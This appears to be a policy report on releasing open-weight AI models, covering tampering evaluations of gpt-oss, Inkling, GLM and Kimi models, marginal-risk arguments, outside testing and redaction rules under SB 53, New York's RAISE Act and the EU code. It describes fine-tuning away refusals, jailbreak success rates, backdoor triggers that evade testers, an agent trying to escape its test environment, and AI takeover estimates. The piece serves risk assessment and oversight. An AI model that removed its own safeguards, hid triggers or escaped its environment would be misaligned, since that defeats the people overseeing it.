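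They also checked whether OpenAI had made gpt-oss less knowledgeable about biology by cutting several biology datasets to about half their size before training. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. UK AISI reports much better results from an experiment with EleutherAI and Oxford, in which models trained without the harmful data resisted hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than models with defences added after training. OpenAI's filtering may have had little effect because it left too much of the data in place.

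Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the help with biology available from open-weight models but did not significantly advance it. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

For hacking, the case for release was strong because an expensive attempt to make the model dangerous had failed, and the model was already poor at the hardest tasks. The case on biological weapons depends more on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, with its abilities fully drawn out, had crossed the kind of threshold that companies set for help with biological weapons. If it had, the fact that the model matched o3 would be a reason not to release it.

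The comparison with other open-weight models is cautious because it probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, and an attacker could probably have improved its rivals too. But OpenAI may have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

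### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a similar study before publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's paper, describes three kinds of test. The company's own tests covered weapons, hacking and general misuse, with prompts in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Finally, the company fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them.

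The altered models gave no new help on those tests and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. The outside testers found nothing that would meaningfully raise the risk above what those models already posed. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make an existing danger easier to exploit, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

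OpenAI's study offers better evidence than Thinking Machines' does. Thinking Machines described training its variants to comply, but it didn't describe any additional training in biology or hacking like OpenAI's. Thinking Machines also published its conclusions without scores, so readers can't see how close the comparisons were.

The two companies also argued for release differently. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and, by way of o3, with a danger threshold. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison with other open-weight models. That comparison shows that Inkling was no more dangerous than what people could already download, but a dangerous model would pass the same test if equally dangerous ones were already available. Thinking Machines recognises this problem. It calls a failure to advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and expects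 to need a different approach as its models get closer to that frontier.

### A lower threshold for open weights

OpenAI measured gpt-oss against the same "High" level it applies to its hosted models. Tse and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

Part of their reasoning is that attackers can get more out of a model than it shows when released. A tampering evaluation largely addresses this by measuring the altered copy. But even if testers knew exactly what that copy could do, releasing the weights would let more people use the model in more settings, and nobody could watch for abuse or cut them off.

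Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model in an attack, and that society can tolerate an average of one success a year. If the model is hosted and its safeguards stop all but ten of them, attacks stay within that limit even if each of the ten has a 10% chance of success with the model's help. If the weights are public, all 1,000 can use the model, and attacks stay within the limit only if each person's chance is no more than 0.1%.

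The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the hosted safeguards. If they stopped only half of the attackers, the hosted model could give each of the remaining 500 a 0.2% chance, only twice the chance from the open model. The argument for a lower threshold therefore gets stronger as companies get better at protecting hosted models. Tse and colleagues accept that this protection is imperfect, since customers can sometimes fine-tune away the refusals of hosted models too.

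The threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. Better network security or stricter checks on DNA orders would let society tolerate a more capable model, and open weights could help defenders by giving them models they can adapt and run on their own. Tse and colleagues therefore think a model that is too dangerous to release at first could become acceptable later. For that to happen, defences would have to improve faster than open-weight models and attackers' access to them.

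Tse and colleagues translate this into three zones. In the green zone, developers can publish weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone they restrict or stage access, and in the red zone they suspend release. This structure is sensible, and Z.AI, a company known for publishing weights, helped write it. But Tse and colleagues don't quantify how much lower the threshold should be, so two developers could apply their rule to the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

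Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether that ability should put a model in the yellow zone or the red one.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly evaluate open-weight models with methods designed for closed ones, which leave out the distinct risks of open weights. They propose "proportional" evaluations that account for those risks, though few developers yet meet their recommendations.

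It would be wasteful to test every small model as thoroughly as gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues suggest scaling the effort by comparison with the best closed models. A release that surpasses those models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. But the best closed models keep improving. A model well below them today might have led the field a year or two ago, and it can do as much harm now as it could then. Developers would do better to fully test any model that reaches a fixed level of danger, however far ahead the closed models have moved.

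### What does the release add?

Advocates of open weights reply that a model's dangerous abilities are no reason to withhold its weights if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. They count only the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness this way, against closed models and other technologies.

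In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that judging the risk of open release requires an analyst to specify the threat, establish how serious it already is without open models, consider existing defences, and show what open models add. For example, a test showing that a model can explain something dangerous is weak evidence against release if a search engine can find the same explanation. They found that research at the time was insufficient to make this assessment for several kinds of misuse.

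The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar view in a July 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

The marginal-risk argument is hard to rebut when attackers can already download a model that is just as capable and just as easy to alter. Withholding another one then deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits and hardly hinders attackers. This was a good argument for releasing Inkling.

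Similar capability is less convincing evidence that a release adds little risk when the comparison is with a hosted model. In its biology tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. Wallace and colleagues used this version to approximate the most an attacker could get from the hosted o3 by tricking it or by breaking a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. But that attacker has to get past the safeguards each time and may lose the account, whereas someone with an altered gpt-oss faces neither problem. The release could therefore add risk even if the two models were equally capable.

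Hosted models are also an unstable baseline. Suppose a developer releases the weights because attackers can already trick a hosted model into giving the same help. If the hosting company fixes the weakness a month later, the comparison that justified the release no longer holds, but the weights are still available.

### Small steps add up

Each open-weight release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each 5% more capable at some dangerous task than the model before it. The tenth would be about 63% more capable than the model the series started from (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If society could cope with an increase of at most 50%, the ninth release would exceed that limit, even though its developer could correctly say that it was only 5% more capable than a model already available.

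Testers might not detect the increase from one model to the next. Some of the gpt-oss results had margins of error several percentage points wide, so each model in a series could look much the same as the last while the total increase kept growing. Because nobody can recall published weights, the baseline can only go up.

In the paper that supported the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues also recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of modest releases could gradually bring open-weight models to "High" or beyond. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

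An absolute limit is the obvious remedy, but it achieves little if only one developer keeps to it. If the developer of the ninth model withholds its weights and a rival releases a similar model two months later, the world has gained only two months. That delay may be worth having if software companies use it to repair flaws that the model could find. It is worth less for biological threats if the defences take years to build. Withholding weights therefore does the most good when a model is well ahead of other open-weight models, because nobody else can soon release an equivalent. The marginal risk of releasing such a model is also high, so the absolute limit and the marginal-risk test both favour withholding it.

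The two approaches give different answers for a model that is dangerous in itself but adds little to what is already available. Releasing another such model may do little immediate harm. But if every developer reasons this way, the absolute limit has no effect once one developer releases a model that crosses it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, after Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4, Greenblatt argued that even a release that would cause many deaths might be justified if it prevented more. He was considering a scenario in which open-weight models could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

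Greenblatt estimated that such open-weight models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with a world in which no such models existed and closed models had good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. His example of the kind of pandemic an attacker might cause was COVID-19, which he put at about 30 million deaths. He thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

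An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about a third of a point, or some chance of pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt called the estimate very uncertain, largely because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to commit such an attack. Better screening of DNA orders would lower the estimate.

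Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To match that, the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights, beyond those of offering the same model as a hosted service, would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1%. He doubted they were that large, so on those grounds alone, release would do net harm.

But Greenblatt also thought there was about a 30% chance that extremely powerful AI systems would eventually escape human control and take over, and he put the expected death toll from AI, through takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20% of humanity. He argued that open weights could reduce this danger because researchers outside the AI companies could fine-tune models freely, study their inner workings and experiment on versions that don't refuse requests. The public would also see what AI can do and might take its risks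 more seriously. He concluded that these benefits probably outweighed the deaths that releasing weights would cause.

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on the difference in scale between the two death tolls. Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, or 16,000 times 100,000. If a year of open release reduced the expected toll from advanced AI by more than one part in 16,000, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. Nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction. He noted that open weights might also help outsiders make AI more capable, which would probably increase the danger.

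The research benefit may also be smaller than Greenblatt assumed. A commenter on his argument said that safety researchers had barely used the full-size DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could get most of the benefit by publishing small models and keeping the large, more dangerous ones private. But a participant in the same discussion expected large open models to become more useful to safety researchers as tools for working with them improve. Greenblatt acknowledged that the case for open weights would be much weaker if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

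He did not recommend release and would not campaign for it, because the downside was certain and the benefit doubtful. He thought it would be aggressive for a company to decide on its own to impose such a risk on everyone. But he also thought people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against release at this level. He wanted developers who went ahead to test their models properly, remove virology from the training data, and press for better screening of DNA orders.

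Greenblatt expected releasing more capable models to do net harm, even after counting the benefits to safety research. He gave three examples: models that could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast; models that could copy themselves and survive without human help; and models that could greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons. Open weights would then increase the larger danger, so there would no longer be a benefit to weigh against the deaths.

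Someone who considers AI takeover much less likely than Greenblatt does should oppose release sooner, once a model can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The gpt-oss study was designed to test whether a model had reached that point. To apply Greenblatt's higher limits, developers would also have to run tampering evaluations for AI research and self-copying. OpenAI left AI self-improvement out of its fine-tuning study because it judged gpt-oss far from dangerous in that area.

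## Can outside testing replace the developer's own disclosure?

Few developers of open-weight models have published anything like OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Advocates of open release argue that this matters less than it seems, because anyone can download the weights and test them. Several outside groups did so in 2026 and learned a good deal, though usually after the weights had been released.

### What developers report

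In late 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the most popular model or model family from each of ten organisations. These were the most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face, by its figures for 15 October, that had released a general-purpose model that year. They searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safety measure and recorded whether the developer had written nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper about each.

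| Safety measure | Model families with any mention of it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to identify the model and trace its derivatives | 0 of 10 |

IBM's report on Granite 3.3 has a dedicated section on training data, while Alibaba and Google wrote at most three sentences on the subject for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. For four model families, including DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, the developers mentioned none of the five measures.

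Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have taken safety measures they didn't mention. They recorded only how much a developer wrote about a measure, not whether it worked. Some of the six developers who discussed training data were describing a late stage of training. Keeping dangerous material out at that stage probably does less to resist tampering than keeping it out from the start. On the other hand, Casper and colleagues gave no credit for the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish, because anyone running the weights can leave those filters out.

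Casper and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gaps. Developers may not use these measures, may use them without saying so, or may have no effective method. A lack of good methods could well explain the silence on tamper-resistant training, since other teams have undone even the best attempts fairly quickly. It does not explain the missing tampering evaluations, because although OpenAI's version was expensive, a basic one needs only a fine-tuned copy of the model and the tests the developer already runs.

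Thinking Machines has since tested altered copies of Inkling, but disclosure for the strongest open-weight models of 2026 is uneven. When Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June, it advertised the model's coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company reported no results for hacking, safeguards, or resistance to attackers who try to hijack the model while it works for someone else. The Next Web reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for the model either. Z.AI disclosed more about GLM-5.3 in August, including its scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

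Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 "experts", the specialised parts of the network that the model switches between. But Moonshot did not say what data it trained K3 on, or how it collected and labelled that data. NVIDIA's description of the model marks those entries "Undisclosed". For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot did say that it had cut hacking data.

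### The incentive not to look

A company that wants to publish a model's weights has a reason not to test altered copies. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such a test would show the model to be too dangerous to release. Testing would cost money and might force the company to cancel the release. If it skips the test, it can publish the weights and truthfully say that it knows of no serious danger.

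A reassuring result could make up for this if customers or regulators demanded one, but so far they mostly haven't. The other nine families in the survey were among the most popular open-weight models in the world, yet none had a published tampering evaluation. Because almost no developer reports one, readers can't infer much from a particular company's silence.

Developers of hosted models also have reasons to avoid bad news, but a bad result harms them less because they can add filters, restrict the model to vetted customers, and still sell it. An open-weight developer who finds a serious danger has to withhold the weights or try to remove the dangerous ability from the model, which may mean repeating expensive training.

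Casper and colleagues likewise see little commercial incentive to develop strong safeguards for open weights, partly because someone can eventually remove any safeguard. They also worry that, without common standards for tampering evaluations, developers could use superficial safeguards to pass weak tests.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the developer alone decides whether to release a model. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Both companies may have had good reasons to judge their models safe, but outsiders had to trust that judgment.

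None of this proves that a particular company avoided a test because it feared the result. OpenAI had the same incentive and tested anyway, perhaps because a disaster would have hurt it more than a delay. Z.AI itself warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

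But skill at hacking also attracts customers, since security companies and programmers want a model that can find flaws. Hardly anyone would choose a model because an altered copy could help make a biological weapon. Developers therefore probably have the strongest incentive not to test for biological risks, and society also has fewer ways to repair the damage from a biological attack.

### What CAISI and SaferAI found in GLM-5.2

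Outsiders can make up for some of this missing information. CAISI didn't need Z.AI's cooperation to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, using a compressed version that Z.AI itself appears to serve to customers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it first reproduced two of the scores Z.AI had published. It then compared GLM-5.2 with other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model:

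| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | No score | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

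Outside testing of GLM-5.2 corrected a claim by its developer, Z.AI, and filled a gap in its disclosure. The model matched Opus 4.8 on science questions but was well behind it on hacking and on rewriting programs. Z.AI had placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the rewriting test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI wrote that test and keeps it private, so a developer can't have trained a model on the answers.

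CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks. It evidently helps with the kind of work it would otherwise refuse when the request looks like an ordinary technical job. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

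According to The Next Web's summary of its results, SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them. SaferAI judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. This evaluation alone might suggest that GLM-5.2 had no working refusals, while CAISI's test with 30 malicious requests alone would suggest that it was fairly well protected. Developers who test their own models also have to choose how to word the tasks, so a second tester with different tasks is valuable even when the first is honest and competent.

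Open weights are much easier than closed models for an independent group to test, and this is the best point in favour of the advocates' reply. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. CAISI measured what the closed models could do by using versions that the public can't get, with the outer safeguards switched off.

But CAISI tested no copies of GLM-5.2 with the trained-in refusals removed, although the open weights allowed it to. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Leaving them out probably made little difference to the attack-building tasks, which the model never refused. It matters more for biology, where CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Its results therefore don't show how much an altered GLM-5.2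 could help someone make a weapon.

### The tests of Kimi models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models, which makes each new result easier to interpret. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in the areas CAISI tested, particularly hacking and mathematics.

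Kimi K3 was a larger advance. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly and published the results before the weights came out. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between reports don't mean much. In the simulated attack on a company, K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

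UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated attack was easier than a real one in some respects, since there were no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Anyone can test, but few do

Anyone may test a model whose weights are public, but the largest ones are expensive to run. Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in about four bits each, which comes to roughly 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take about ten of them. Fine-tuning all the weights would take several times as much memory. A university laboratory that could easily examine an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore be unable to examine Kimi K3.

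The groups that can afford to test models tend to concentrate on the leading ones. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its July tests because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes another test of GLM-5.2, which the AI security company Irregular ran on its own machines. Irregular found that the model was strongest on short technical tasks and that it also solved three tasks requiring several steps and a change of approach when the first attempt failed.

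It makes sense for outside testers to focus on the leading model, since it is the one most likely to add a new danger, but as a result several groups examine the same model while many other models get little attention. Casper and colleagues describe testing thousands of derivative models as an unsolved problem, because each tampering evaluation needs new computation and the models differ in design.

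Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) claims that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". That claim was somewhat too strong by July 2026, when CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also included safeguard tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned its study from the security firm Superagent. The study found that Claude Opus 4.8's safeguards held up much better than the three open-weight models' safeguards against automated attacks that adapted to each model's answers.

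Some testers also have an interest in the result. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.AI. Their conclusion that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself still deserves weight, because rivals and governments can download the model and check. The comparison of safeguards is less relevant to the most serious attackers, who can run GLM-5.3 on their own machines and remove its refusals entirely.

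Developers can make independent testing harder too. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to spare good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put up legal or technical obstacles to such research. A government institute can probably ignore the risk of legal action more easily than a graduate student can.

### What the weights do not reveal

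Even a well-funded tester with a complete copy of the model can't learn everything its developer knows. If the training data is private, a low score on virology is hard to interpret. It might come from careful filtering, poor training, or the wording of the question. An attacker would have to teach the model any material that was thoroughly filtered out, but a better prompt might be enough if the wording was the problem.

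AISI could measure the finished Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability on its simulated networks, but not how much Moonshot's cut in hacking data had reduced that ability. That would require comparing it with a version trained without the cut, which only Moonshot could do. Other developers would benefit from knowing the result before they tried the same thing.

Casper and colleagues discuss a possible remedy called proof of training. A developer would use cryptography to prove that it had trained the model in a particular way, for instance without a certain kind of data, while keeping the rest of the process private. Such proofs currently require too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of items of training data, and the developer would still have to choose to produce one.

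Secrecy about training data also makes outside tests less reliable. A model may have memorised a public benchmark's questions and answers from its training data. A tester who can't inspect that data has to write new questions and keep them private, as CAISI did for its programming test. Outsiders then can't check those questions.

The weights also contain no record of the developer's internal results. Suppose a company fine-tuned five copies of a model for biological misuse, found that four were harmless, and published only those four results. An outsider might never try the method that made the fifth harmful. A developer may also have had near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, staff might have stopped an AI agent trying to escape its test environment during training. If they then changed the training, the released model might never do this in an outside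 test. Knowing about the episode would still help anyone building a similar agent, but they would learn about it only if the company disclosed it.

An outside tester can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so a tester may run a thousand tests and find nothing wrong because none of them used the trigger. Casper and colleagues note that the risk of backdoors grows when many parties modify and redistribute a model, as often happens with open weights.

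### Late results

The greatest weakness of relying on outsiders is timing. Most of the major outside tests of 2026 appeared after the weights were public:

| Model | Weights public | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI finished on 8 July, 22 days later |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July, four days before the deadline |
| GLM-5.3 | About the end of August | CAISI published on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September |
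| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | AISI published in December |

CAISI took about three weeks to report on GLM-5.2, which is quick for a report of that scope. But the weights were already public, so the report couldn't inform the decision to release them. If CAISI had found that a cheap modification made GLM-5.2 a serious biological danger, it could have warned governments and DNA suppliers, but nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

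Hospitals and software companies can still use late results to learn what attackers may now be able to do, and the results can influence the next release. Z.AI published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, but after CAISI and UK AISI had both tested that model, it published scores for GLM-5.3 and delayed the weights. The outside attention may have encouraged this, though GLM-5.3's greater ability would be enough to explain it.

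Kimi K3 was the exception because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Moonshot left a similar gap with K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October with the weights due on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Outsiders can test a model during such a gap, but not in the way they could with the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

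Tse and colleagues argue that properly auditing an open-weight model requires full access to its weights and internal states, because an attacker will have both. Before release, outsiders can get that access only from the developer. After release they no longer need the developer's permission, but the decision the audit should have informed has already been made. A tampering evaluation can therefore inform that decision, and prevent harm, only if the developer runs one or lets someone else do it before release.

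An early result also has to reach someone willing to act on it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes how Moonshot published K3's weights and a technical report despite the testers' findings about its safeguards. That choice was defensible, since K3 was well behind the best closed models. But the decision was Moonshot's alone, and would have been even if the results had been much worse.

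## What may developers redact, and who checks the redactions?

Outsiders have to rely on the developer's own documents for anything the weights don't reveal. California requires the largest developers to publish some of these documents, New York will from January 2027, and a European code of practice goes further. All three let developers remove passages from the public version, but they differ on who may read the full text.

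### California's redaction clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The rest need only publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy.

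Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer make redactions that are necessary for any of these purposes:

- protecting its trade secrets
- protecting its own cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
- complying with federal or state law

The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years. For example, it could replace a paragraph with a note that it removed details of a biological test to protect the public. If even that note would cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent, the developer can say less, because it must describe the redaction only as far as the reason for redacting allows.

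The developer decides which redactions are necessary. The clause doesn't require it to ask permission or send anyone the full text, so the unredacted copy it keeps for five years would probably matter most if the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, took the developer to court. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that cut a damaging result but kept a reassuring sentence about it could break this rule even if it had labelled the cut. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

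Developers can also leave things out without redacting them, because the law requires summaries, which aren't expected to list everything they omit. Suppose a developer tests twelve altered copies of a model and one result is alarming. If it publishes all twelve results with that one blacked out, it has to explain the redaction, but it can avoid explaining anything by writing that the tests "generally" found little added risk. Only the ban on misleading statements might prohibit that wording.

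Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that the redaction clause covers only published documents, so developers presumably can't redact what they send to the state. That could be a problem if it includes another company's confidential information. Even in published documents, the only trade secrets the clause protects are the developer's own. To redact a supplier's secret, the developer would have to argue that some other law requires the redaction. Martinez warns that developers could breach a confidentiality agreement by redacting too little or break SB 53 by redacting too much.

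### What Europe and New York do differently

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets different disclosure rules for the regulator and the public. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it, and its full model report by the time the model goes on the market. Only national security laws can justify redactions in the model report. The company can deliver that report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

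The full report must cover most of what outsiders complain is missing. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the major risks, an account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. Companies can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure on public summaries doesn't require them to mark or justify what they remove.

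New York nearly adopted a stronger rule than California's. The original bill for its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have let the Attorney General read a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version follows California's law and puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services, rather than the Attorney General, in charge.

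The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction clause almost word for word and drops the Attorney General's right to the full protocol. But the act lets the new office make rules about sending it frameworks, which might restore some of that access.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
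| Who must receive the full text | Nobody | Nobody, unless the new office makes a rule | The AI Office |
| What the public version can leave out | Material covered by the five grounds | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain a removal? | Yes, as far as the reason allows | The same | Not under the measure on public summaries |
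| How long the developer keeps the details | Five years | Five years | At least ten years for technical documentation |

The rewrite also changed how long developers must keep the full text. The original bill required them to keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, an open-weight developer might have had to keep its records indefinitely. Under the final version, as in California, it can delete them after five years. If someone uses an open-weight model in an attack in the sixth year, the developer may no longer have the redacted passages to give investigators.

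### How publishing the weights changes each ground

Information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't have it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Published weights don't qualify, and neither does anything people can easily work out from them. A developer can't plausibly redact as a trade secret the number of layers in a model that anyone can download, or its score on a public benchmark that any rival can run.

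Training data and methods can still be trade secrets, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the weights. They are also what safety researchers most need the developer to disclose. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking data from the training set for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that did the same could probably redact its list of data sources from a document covered by SB 53 as a trade secret. It would have more trouble justifying redacting how much data it removed, or how much the removal lowered the model's hacking scores, since either number would do little to help a rival build a better model.

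Cybersecurity is a weaker reason for redaction after a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer no longer needs to hide how it protects a file that anyone can download. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the security of "unreleased" weights only. The EU code's security commitment ends for a model when its developer publishes the weights. The commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, so one company's release can free other companies from the duty to guard their weaker closed models.

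But a company that has published one model still has others to protect, probably on the same computers. It may also hold dangerous versions of the published model, such as the copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI altered for its tests. Details of how the company stores these models could help someone steal them.

California lets a developer redact information on cybersecurity grounds only to protect its own security, not that of people who run the model. A method for getting past a published model's refusals doesn't threaten the developer's systems, so a developer that wanted to redact it would have to cite public safety.

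The case for redacting a weakness is stronger when the model is open-weight. Developers can't repair old copies, so the reason for the redaction may never expire. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a date by which a developer must reconsider a redaction.

Public safety is an awkward reason for an open-weight developer to give for a redaction, though. If reading about an ability would endanger the public, giving everyone a model with that ability seems worse. The redaction can still be justified, because a test question may be hazardous even if the model fails it, and a training method that made an altered copy dangerous might work on other models too. But if the redacted passage describes what the released model can do, a regulator should ask why the company released the model.

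Releasing a model's weights has the least effect on two grounds for redaction, national security and the duty to obey other laws. A classified test result remains classified after the weights are released. The wording of these grounds matters for Chinese developers, who make the strongest open-weight models. SB 53's versions cover only American national security and American law, so a Chinese developer that fell under the act couldn't cite China's secrecy laws to justify a redaction. The EU code's exception covers any national security law that applies to the company, which could include China's. If a developer cited a Chinese law, the AI Office might be unable to check whether that law required the redaction.

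### Redactions in the documents of 2026

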